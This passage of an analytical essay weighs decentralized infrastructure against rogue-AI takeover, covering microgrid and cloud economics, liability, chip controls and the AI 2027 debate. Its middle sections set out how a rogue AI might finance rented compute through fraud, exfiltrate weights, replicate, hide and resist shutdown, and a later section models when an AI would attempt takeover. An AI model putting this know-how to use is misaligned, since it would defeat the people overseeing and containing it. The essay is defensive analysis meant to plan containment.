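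A complete microgrid costs $2–5 million per MW, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Microgrid Overview* (2024), which relies on a study from 2018. A newer survey by Xendee found an average of $3.62 million per MW, compared with $3.9 million per MW for expanding the grid and its power plants, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *DER Developers Choosing Multi-Asset Microgrids, Often Off-Grid*. Xendee sells software for designing microgrids, so it has an interest in that comparison. The Department of Energy advises communities to consider cheaper measures too, such as strengthening existing lines and protecting power stations against the weather.

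### Two clouds, or none

The cost of running a service on several cloud providers depends mainly on how much spare capacity the service keeps. If n providers share the work equally and any one may fail, the others must be able to take over its share, so the service needs n ÷ (n − 1) times its normal capacity. It needs double with two providers, 1.5 times with three and 1.25 times with five. Adding providers reduces the amount of idle equipment, but engineers have to keep the service working on each one.

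Keeping only a copy of the data with a second provider is much cheaper than running the service there too. At Amazon's standard rate of about 9 cents a gigabyte, moving 10 terabytes out of its cloud costs roughly $900. But after a failure, the organization has to start its service from the copy, which could take hours or days.

Leaving the cloud can even save money. The software company 37signals moved its applications onto about $700,000 worth of its own servers in 2023. It cut its yearly cloud bill from $3.2 million to $1.3 million and expected to save more than $10 million over five years. Its founders campaign for leaving the cloud, and many companies lack its steady demand and skilled staff. Schleswig-Holstein, the German state that moved its mailboxes off Microsoft's software, expected to save over €15 million in license fees in 2026 after a one-time investment of €9 million. For organizations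 like these, the risk of defending their own servers badly may be a bigger drawback of independence than the expense.

### How well small operators defend themselves

In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The flaw affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, but not Microsoft's cloud version. When customers run their own copies, thousands of administrators have to install each fix quickly, and some of them are slow to do it.

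US waterworks have many independent owners and often weak security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2024 that more than 70% of the utilities it had recently inspected failed basic cybersecurity standards, The Record reports. Some still used default passwords. Large systems can be insecure too. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) examined systems for weaknesses visible from outside. It covered 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Report* (2024). Cybersecurity Dive reports that 97 had critical or high-risk weaknesses and another 211 had less serious ones.

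Those 308 systems served an average of about 355,000 people each, compared with about 110,000 for the systems without visible weaknesses. Large utilities have more equipment online, so a scan has more to find, and this scan left out the tens of thousands of smaller systems. The result is still a reason not to assume that merging waterworks would make them secure.

Small hospitals have fewer resources. SecurityInfoWatch's *Rural Hospitals Turn to Threat Intelligence Networks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Defenses* cites a Microsoft paper that found 65% of rural hospitals lacked adequate email security, though Microsoft sells such security. *Small hospitals and clinics emerge as big targets for cyberattacks* (Southwick, 2025) reports that ransomware groups increasingly target hospitals and clinics with modest means. Many small hospitals also connect to larger ones, and Health-ISAC's *Enhancing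 Cybersecurity in Rural Hospitals* warns that the small hospitals can become the easiest way into the larger hospitals' networks.

Ransomware attacks are more likely to hit urban hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which hospitals are most vulnerable to ransomware attacks*, but rural patients may suffer more from them. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health compared 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals hit by ransomware between 2016 and 2021. The median trip to the nearest hospital that was not under attack took over 30 minutes for rural patients and under 10 for urban ones.

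Large providers fail less often, but more people suffer when they do. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, through a remote-access page that didn't require a second proof of identity. Hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid, and the attack cost its parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year.

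Suppose 100 hospitals can either run their own systems, each with a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year, or share one provider with a 1% chance. If they run their own, an average of about five hospitals go down each year. If they share, the average falls to one, but only because there is a 1% chance each year of losing all 100 at once. Sharing a provider is better unless each hospital's failure does more than five times as much harm when all of them fail together. It could well do that much, since patients would have no working hospital nearby.

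A small operator can also get expert help without handing over control. In 2025 the EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with the utilities to fix them, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). Water Online (2026) reports that the agency said many solutions are free or cheap. An adviser who only reports weaknesses to the operator does not create the kind of control point that a company with permanent remote access does.

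### What outages cost

Recent outages have cost from hundreds of millions to many billions of dollars. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38–581 million from the Amazon outage of October 2025. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the Iberian blackout cost the country €1.6 billion. The Texas power cuts of February 2021 did far more damage because they lasted days in freezing weather. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80–130 billion.

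The value of lost load is economists' term for the harm from each unit of electricity that people want and can't get. A 2024 study by the consultancy Brattle for the Texas grid operator put it at about $35,700 per MWh for a one-hour outage, hundreds of times the usual wholesale price. A rough calculation for Spain gives a lower figure, €8,000 per MWh. The country was using about 25 gigawatts when the grid collapsed, so if half of that demand went unmet on average over the 16 hours of recovery, people lost 200,000 MWh. Factories can make up some of their lost production the next day, which may explain part of the difference. Both figures are averages, and an hour without power matters much more to a dialysis patient than to an office.

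Suppose a site that constantly uses 1 MW builds a microgrid for $3.5 million. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, that comes to about $330,000 a year. By a rough estimate using the Texas value, the microgrid pays for itself if it prevents about nine hours of outages a year. The average US customer lost power for 11 hours in 2024, a bad hurricane year, and for roughly half that in a typical year of the previous decade.

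So in a typical year the microgrid falls about $130,000 short. Cutting the site's electricity bill by about 12% would close the gap, assuming it pays 13 cents a kilowatt-hour. Three microgrids in a California program saved 20–58% on energy and demand charges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, though electricity is unusually expensive there. For some businesses, avoiding outages is enough to justify a microgrid. Siemens expects one at a power-equipment factory to prevent $450,000 a year in lost production, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Microgrid Resilience Expected to Yield $450K/Year in Savings for Siemens Manufacturing Facility*. At the same interest rate, that would justify spending about $4.8 million.

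### The break-even rule

A rare disaster needs a different calculation, because nobody can count how many hours of it a measure prevents each year. Let L be the loss and Δp the amount by which a measure lowers the yearly chance of it. The measure is worth up to

Δp × L

a year. If it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth up to 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Such a loss wouldn't require a takeover. Lloyd's of London estimated in 2023 that a major attack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

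Whether dispersion is worth paying for depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of the loss it guards against. The table is for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss.

| Assumed yearly chance of the loss | Reduction in percentage points | Most the measure is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | $100 million |
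| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | $1 million |

Nobody can say which row is right for an AI takeover, because there are no past cases to estimate from. The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess.

Pointing to the size of the possible loss doesn't help decide whether dispersion is worth its cost, because a large enough loss would justify almost any measure, including almost any shutdown. US agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, lowering the yearly chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in a million would be worth more than $4 billion a year.

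Comparing measures is easier because it doesn't require estimating the probability p of a takeover or the loss L it would cause. A measure that removes a share r of the risk and costs C has a benefit per dollar of r × p × L ÷ C. Since p and L are the same for every measure, the better buy is the one with the higher r ÷ C. People who disagree about the chance of a takeover can therefore still agree that an offline backup protects more per dollar than a second chip industry.

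Everyday benefits matter even more. Let B be what a measure saves each year in storms, wars, breakdowns and ransomware attacks. It is then worth buying if

p > (C − B) ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a national program costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. With no everyday benefits, it is worth buying only if the yearly chance of that loss is above 1%. If it also saves $900 million a year in ordinary outages, the threshold falls to 0.1%. If those savings cover the full cost, the program is worth buying however unlikely the loss is. Tested backups, stored fuel and crews who can work switches by hand probably come close to covering their cost this way at many sites, because hospitals and utilities already face ransomware and storms. The case for splitting a market among many suppliers, or writing the same software several times, depends much more on the threat of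 a deliberate attacker.

Some measures designed for storms need a small change to work against an AI as well. When a hospital buys a microgrid, for example, requiring local instead of cloud control would probably add little to the price, while replacing the equipment later could be expensive.

### Why owners buy too little

A measure may save society more than it costs and still lose money for whoever has to buy it. Suppose a port could spend $1 million a year to prevent losses averaging $3 million a year, of which $500,000 would fall on the port and the rest on its customers. The port would lose $500,000 a year by buying the measure, although the port and its customers together would gain $2 million.

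Something like this happened when a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organizations. Suppliers had no say in how the carmaker protected its computers. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company. The guarantee may have saved jobs, but a large company that expects a rescue has less reason to pay for protection.

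Connected companies can also discourage each other from investing in security. In 2003 the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analyzed what happens when a break-in can spread from an unprotected partner. Suppose good security would save a company $1 million a year and costs $800,000. If there is a 30% chance that an attacker gets in through the partner anyway, the security saves only $700,000, so the company will buy it only if the partner is protected too. Both may stay unprotected even though both would gain if they both bought security, which is an argument for requiring them to buy it.

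### Mandates, subsidies and liability

A mandate solves that problem directly, but its costs fall hardest on small operators. A compliance program that costs $200,000 a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a utility that brings in $100 million a year and 20% at one that brings in $1 million. The small utility may sell itself to a larger one, so a rule meant to increase resilience can reduce the number of independent operators. Owners may also resist. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction. Mandates also tend to push operators toward the same approved products, which creates shared weaknesses, so a rule should specify what must keep working and let operators choose the equipment.

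Subsidies suit operators that can't afford protection and whose failure would hurt others. The US government is sending states $50 billion over five years to improve rural health care, and they may spend some of it on cybersecurity, MedCity News reports. But the same money also has to cover doctors and clinics. Water utilities can get federal money too. The EPA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Evaluation of the Use of Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Funds* (2026) that water systems remain at risk without investment in resilience, and it considered the agency's response to one recommendation unresolved. However, a subsidy can pay for protection the owner would have bought anyway.

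If an AI takes over equipment in the course of causing a catastrophe, for example by hacking, Buterin would consider holding the equipment's owners or operators liable. He expects this to give people everywhere a reason to secure their computers and biological laboratories, without an official having to decide how. He otherwise prefers holding the users of AI liable, because they decide what it does, but many of them couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he looked for others who could.

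Many equipment owners couldn't pay either. An owner can't lose more than it has, so if H is the harm, A the owner's assets and p the yearly chance of a hijacking that causes the harm, its expected liability is

p × the smaller of H and A

Suppose a clinic with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of a security failure that causes $1 billion in harm. Full liability would cost it an average of $10 million a year, but it can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $20,000 a year and it has little reason to spend more than that on security. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would charge careless owners more. But insurers avoid disasters that hit all their customers at once. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its cyber policies to exclude large state-backed attacks, and a worldwide attack by an AI would be just as hard to insure.

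Owners who do have something to lose might avoid liability by giving up their equipment. A hospital that moves its records from its own servers to Amazon's no longer owns the servers that an AI could hijack. Amazon can afford better security, so there may be fewer hijackings, but a proposal meant to decentralize infrastructure would then have strengthened a control point. Liability might also tempt owners to hide a break-in, even though containing an AI depends on learning of break-ins quickly. Hugging Face reported its intrusion within days, and it might have hesitated if disclosure had exposed it to claims for whatever the agents did next.

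Buterin himself warns against imposing liability everywhere, because freedom from lawsuits lets small innovators take part. He also admits that liability wouldn't restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe. Another of his principles, in effect a tax on control, suggests a better version, in which liability would rise with the number of other people's systems an owner can command. An inverter manufacturer able to switch off 10 gigawatts would then face heavy liability, while a clinic with one server would face almost none. A company could reduce its liability by giving up remote access it didn't need, and owners who reported a break-in promptly could owe less.

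Even this version of liability would work mainly by making companies pay for smaller disasters. A court can order a company to pay damages for a regional blackout, but no company could pay for a takeover, and there might be no independent court left to order payment. A mandate that limits remote access in advance is therefore safer than the threat of a lawsuit afterwards for the few companies whose equipment could black out a country.

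## Does dispersion help a rogue AI hide?

Limits on remote access make equipment harder for an AI to seize, but they can also make it harder to stop an AI that is already running on it. If a rogue AI runs in three data centers, officials can find the owners and tell them to cut the power, but if it runs on thousands of machines with thousands of owners, officials may not know whom to call, and some owners may refuse or never answer.

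### Local services and local computing power

This worry mainly concerns compute. An AI can't run on grain stores, paper records or hand-operated valves, and small power systems can support very little computing. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for running large models, draws about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. The rural clinic described earlier gets about 80 kilowatt-hours from its solar panels on a summer day, enough to run such a server for eight hours if the clinic switched off everything else.

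Large private power supplies can make an AI harder to shut down. The AI company xAI ran its Memphis data center partly on gas turbines next to the building while it waited for a full grid connection. A government couldn't stop an AI in a data center like that by ordering the grid operator to cut the line. Generators that keep a hospital running through a shutdown would hinder containment at a data center, so emergency rules should treat the two differently. For example, they could require large data centers to have a manual switch that disconnects their own generators as well as the grid.

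Local-first software disperses storage. A 20-terabyte disk costs a few hundred dollars and could hold the weights of a very large model, and encryption would hide them. But a stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto hardware that can run it.

### What an AI would need to keep running

To keep operating outside anyone's control, an AI would need hardware, money and some way of going unnoticed. The hardware depends mostly on the model's size, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory:

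memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. People often compress each one to 4 bits, which somewhat reduces quality. The table compares the best gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory, with servers that have 640 GB.

| Parameters | Memory needed at 4 bits | Gaming cards | Servers with eight H100s |
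|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 157 | 8 |

Buterin's home assistant has 35 billion parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so the last row is only an illustration. The figures leave out the memory a model needs while it runs.

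Gaming cards in 157 different homes would be a poor substitute for eight servers. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model in order. If each step between homes took 20 milliseconds, one token would take about three seconds, while Buterin's laptop produces 90 tokens a second. The network could work on many requests at once, but each line of reasoning would be nearly 300 times slower than on the laptop. If each machine was on 99% of the time, all 157 would be on together only about 21% of the time. Spare machines would help, but would add hardware and traffic that someone could notice.

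Rented servers would work much better. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight servers (64 chips) would cost about $1.7 million a year. Crime could pay for that, since American victims reported losing about $2.8 billion to fraudulent business emails in 2024, and 1% of that would rent hardware for 16 copies of the largest model in the table. No one can stop all fraud, but checking who rents 64 advanced chips is more manageable because few companies sell that much capacity. An order for a single server would attract less attention.

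An AI that started inside a laboratory would also have to get its weights out. Sending 5,000 GB at 100 megabits a second takes more than four and a half days. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, partly so that staff have time to notice a theft.

A rogue AI becomes harder to hide as it grows, because committing more fraud and running more copies leaves behind more victims, payments and network traffic. A few copies that do almost nothing might stay hidden for years, but they wouldn't be taking control of anything. Legitimate companies also have far more chips than a rogue AI could easily get. Sienicki and Sienicki list persistence as only one of the conditions for catastrophe, along with capability, autonomy and access. A hidden AI becomes much more dangerous if it can wait for an opportunity, such as a war, or if another AI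 inside a government or company helps it.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests cover many of the necessary skills: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute and staying there. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

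The tests simplify what an AI would have to do, and they ran in a closed environment that simulated some outside services, such as payment processors. The UK AI Security Institute says that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it lacks even one of the component skills, but that passing every test doesn't prove it can. A real attempt would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an attempt had four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it would succeed about 13% of the time. Ten undetected attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%, so detecting failed attempts matters a great deal.

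The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had seen no evidence of any trying to replicate unprompted. That judgment covers models released up to October 2025, and later ones are considerably more capable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found in 2026 that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" inside four leading AI companies. An AI inside its developer already has hardware and electricity, so this finding is weak evidence about whether it could survive outside.

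In November 2024, METR analyzed whether AI agents could survive and multiply outside their developers' control, which it called rogue replication. According to the Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people, and thought that shutting down hidden groups of machines would be impractical. This doesn't show that an AI would succeed, since many moderate obstacles can add up. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

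### Open models and rented chips

An AI built on an open-weight model wouldn't need to escape. People around the world already run copies of these models legitimately, so finding one on a computer wouldn't show that it was rogue, and investigators would have to work out what it was doing. The UK AI Security Institute reports that anyone can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals, and that its developer can't repair copies other people hold. Using outside data, the institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. This gives defenders some time to prepare for the capabilities of the best closed models before anyone can download a similarly capable one.

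Some networks let owners rent their chips to strangers without going through a large cloud company. David and Daniil Liberman, the founders of one such network, Gonka, want it to make the big cloud companies optional. In *We watched social media concentrate*, Liberman and Liberman (2026) write that the United States controls about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and China about 15%. They present this as a danger to everyone else, though they have a commercial interest in that view. The same figures are encouraging for containment, because two governments acting together could reach about 90% of the hardware.

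Peer-to-peer networks are tiny by comparison, but the last row of the table involves only 64 chips, so a network far too small to compete with Amazon could still host a copy of a powerful model. Its operators could reduce this risk by checking the identity of anyone who places a large order and keeping the ability to remove customers. Both measures would make the network less open, and openness is its main attraction for people who distrust the large companies.

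Training needs much more hardware than running a finished model, and it is how an AI would make itself substantially more capable. It usually happens in one place because the chips exchange data constantly, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work longer between exchanges. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. In 2026 a project called Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using contributors connected over the internet. A common rule of thumb gives the computation as

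6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in 2025, a thousand times as many. Dispersed training would therefore have to grow much larger before it helped a rogue AI overtake its pursuers. It would also be hard to hide, because many machines would have to run heavy workloads for weeks while exchanging data.

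### Shutting down an AI that has already spread

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that has spread around the world. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, so its pessimistic results don't apply to an AI that is still in a few known places.

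Vermeer's most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, so the data centers might survive while the power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. He doubts that all the conditions for this to work could be met.

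Shutting down the internet is less destructive but very difficult, because nobody controls all of it.

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between networks | Nearly the whole internet would be unreachable if the largest network companies withdrew their routes | Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks |
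| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have US headquarters | Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | The 10–20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables carry most traffic | There are over 1,000 other exchanges, plus private links and satellites |

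Attacking the largest exchanges would exploit the weakness that Albert and colleagues found in networks with hubs. But slowing most traffic is easier than stopping an adversary from communicating. Copies of an AI could coordinate with short messages that need little capacity, while banks and hospitals would lose services that need much more. Vermeer adds that people would still have to remove the AI from each machine and organize that work without the internet.

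Vermeer also considers using other AI programs against the rogue AI. One type would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, and another would hunt the rogue AI down and delete it. The hunter could have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But a hunter given enough independence to win might itself get out of control, and strict limits might make it lose. He thinks such programs are more promising than his other options, though still speculative. He mainly advises planning with other countries in advance and preventing the situation from arising.

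Any response also depends on knowing who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise showed that identifying the attacker was a key need. This is harder when the machines involved are scattered among many owners, especially if some owners are abroad.

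### Keeping chips in a few monitored places

Vermeer's results support keeping advanced chips in a few known places, which is the opposite of dispersion. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that large collections of AI chips are hard to hide, that governments can count them and deny people access to them, and that only a few companies make them. Supporters of the policy compare advanced chips to the material for nuclear weapons and want governments to track sales, inspect inventories and require chips to report their location.

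The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, proposed a treaty in November 2025. Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Covenant-72B, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, would fall in the monitored range.

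In the table above, the 10-trillion-parameter model needs 64 H100s and could legally run only in a monitored facility, while the trillion-parameter model needs eight and could run outside one. The treaty would therefore restrict the largest models most, and its limits would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less hardware. The treaty also depends on inspectors finding smuggled chips and on countries such as the United States and China agreeing to it.

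One objection to concentrating compute is that a facility holding much of the world's supply would be worth capturing. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a discussion of AI and cyber risk were significantly concerned that security at frontier AI companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of model weights. An AI that took over a large data center from inside would gain far more than one that got into a few hundred home computers. MIRI can answer that its treaty would keep the most dangerous models from existing, but a government that ran the facilities might later decide to use them.

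Monitoring doesn't require putting all the chips under one organization's control, though. A hundred registered data centers with fifty owners would be almost as easy to find as ten with one owner, and an intruder who took over one company would get only that company's share of the chips.

### Goertzel's decentralized AI

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the decentralized AI project SingularityNET, would disperse the AI itself. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he says an open network with many participants is probably safer than a powerful AI locked inside a company or government laboratory. He wants the network to belong to everyone, so that no single owner can direct it for selfish purposes.

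He admits that forking is a weak point in his case. Someone could copy part of the network, remove its beneficial goals and run the copy for their own ends. His solution is to make sure that no part worth stealing is dangerous by itself:

capability of any part a thief could copy < danger level < capability of the whole network

To achieve this, the network would divide up the component that chooses each next step of reasoning. In a simple form of secret sharing, three machines could hold the number 42 as pieces that add up to it, such as 15, 90 and −63. With randomly chosen pieces and suitable arithmetic, any two pieces reveal nothing about the total. Related methods let machines calculate with their pieces without assembling the secret. A thief would have to corrupt a large group of live machines or train an imitation by watching the network. Because encryption is slow, Goertzel would use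 it only for the most valuable choices and do the rest of the reasoning without it.

Goertzel acknowledges that a legitimate group of participants could still ask the AI to do something harmful, that an attacker could create enough fake participants to form a group, and that one carelessly written log file could expose the secret. He adds that the network would lack full protection in its early days and that work on the mathematics has only begun.

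The design also does little about the more important danger here, that the network itself might go wrong. The whole network is above the danger level by Goertzel's own condition. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and any 600 of them can produce the next step. To stop it, people would have to get at least 401 machines to withdraw, and their owners might live in dozens of countries and earn money by taking part. The encryption that keeps out thieves could also keep investigators from seeing why the AI chose a step. Goertzel says the network would still need working human governance. Until someone shows that thousands of strangers can quickly decide to stop it, his design seems better at preventing theft than at allowing a shutdown.

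### Chips that need permission to run

Buterin's proposed hardware pause would separate the power to stop an AI from the power to use it. Each new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. None of these bodies could use the signatures to run the chips for its own purposes. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the rule to them.

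The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't stop one country's chips and leave another's running. Buterin prefers this to a legal order to shut down, because governments would probably exempt their own militaries. The pause would cut the world's available compute by 90–99%, which he thinks could decide whether a fast-improving AI defeats the people trying to stop it.

Requiring all three signatures makes it hard for an AI to keep the chips running but easy for it to cause a shutdown. Suppose the AI has an independent 10% chance of capturing each signing body.

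| Signatures required | Chance the AI can keep the chips running | Chance the AI can shut them all down |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

If the worst outcome is a takeover, Buterin's choice to require all three bodies to sign is reasonable, since people can recover from an unwanted pause. The bodies would still need separate staff and signing equipment.

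The weekly schedule is too slow for some emergencies. After the bodies decided to stop, the chips could keep running for up to seven days on the last set of signatures. The intrusion at Hugging Face took less time than that. Daily signatures would shorten the delay, but a brief communications failure could then halt AI services worldwide.

Old chips are another problem, since only new ones would have the component. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip had the component, it would take just over three years to cover 90% of the stock and almost seven to cover 99%. By then, some dangerous models might run on laptops, which the control wouldn't cover.

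Stopping every industrial chip would also stop those that hospitals, utilities and security teams depend on. A hospital that used a cloud model to schedule staff and check prescriptions might struggle from the first day of a pause, and its managers would press the three bodies to start signing again. It could tolerate a much longer pause if it could do this work with a small model on its own computers, or with trained staff and paper.

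## Would dispersed defenses hold against a far more capable AI?

Hand-operated valves, offline backups and chips that need permission to run could obstruct an AI about as capable as its opponents. Many AI safety researchers doubt that these defenses would stop a superintelligence, which might find a way around each one faster than people could respond. Buterin and several of these researchers debated this in July 2025 while discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI wins the trust of its developer and the US government.

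### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030 and spends about three months covering grassland and ice caps with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them quietly infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

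In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the AI 2027 scenario makes the leading AI far more powerful while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

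He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. People who learned at once that they were infected, and isolated themselves, could cut it another threefold, and modestly stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

These are illustrative guesses, and they assume that everyone has the protection. If the measures cover only a share *a* of infections, the spread falls to 1 − *a* + *a*/18 of its former level. The measures would have to cover 71% of infections to stop a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to three others, and 99% to stop one as contagious as measles, which spreads to about 15. An attacker could also release a pathogen that the tests don't recognize, which removes the factor of three and leaves a sixfold reduction. To detect such pathogens, Buterin proposes monitoring the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences. An attacker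 who released a pathogen in thousands of places would also depend less on its spreading from person to person.

Buterin says that protecting more than a small community of hobbyists requires three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, including defenses against disease and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
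- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

He thinks the first could go either way. Governments might all rely on one contractor, or they might combine local and open-source technology. For the second, he extrapolates a falling rate of software bugs from a survey compiled by an AI tool, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't write secure code for the few systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario suggests. This argument helps only if some of the copies work for the defenders. For the third, he wants people to use varied sources of information and a local AI, loyal to its user, that checks what they read. He thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key programmers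 had such an AI.

Buterin doesn't claim that people would win cleanly. He argues that a high chance of an attack even partly failing would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Suppose the AI values total control at 100, a failed attack at 0 and its present position at W. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success p satisfies

p × 100 > W

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the AI's present position is worth 90, it needs more than a 90% chance of success to justify trying. If people are about to shut it down and its position is worth only 10, a chance just above 10% is enough. The argument for dispersed defenses is therefore strongest for an AI that has much to lose and can wait.

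An AI also doesn't have to kill everyone to take over. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission. Defenses that saved the other 99% would count as a large success by Buterin's standard, but they wouldn't prevent that takeover.

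### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival company with a loyal AI could prepare against any particular attack, but objects that no such AI exists in the scenario's takeover ending. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, wrongly thinks its own AI is loyal. It also absorbs or ruins its competitors, so misaligned AIs develop nearly all the new technology. Academics or small companies might eventually learn to build a loyal AI, but it would be weaker and arrive late, and OpenBrain's AI could hinder them with regulation and distractions.

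The leading AI could also supply defenses that don't work. Viliam, a commenter, suggests it could invent a deadly virus and then sell filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be hard to do with ordinary filters, which catch particles mainly by size, but easier with a vaccine or a virus detector.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, replies that sabotage might be detectable. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts list their own 50. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would act on such evidence. He says that if outside experts listed the ten best ways to stop OpenAI from gathering unaccountable power, and OpenAI was doing none of them, the public still wouldn't be convinced that it was malicious.

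Lukas Finnveden, another participant, points out that a company has far more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted defenses built, but in his scenario the leaders trust it and only a few junior employees worry. Davidson's test is easy enough to be worth running anyway, though it would catch a missing idea more easily than a hidden flaw in a good one. The Hugging Face attack somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view, since OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs from agents that were far from superhuman at deception.

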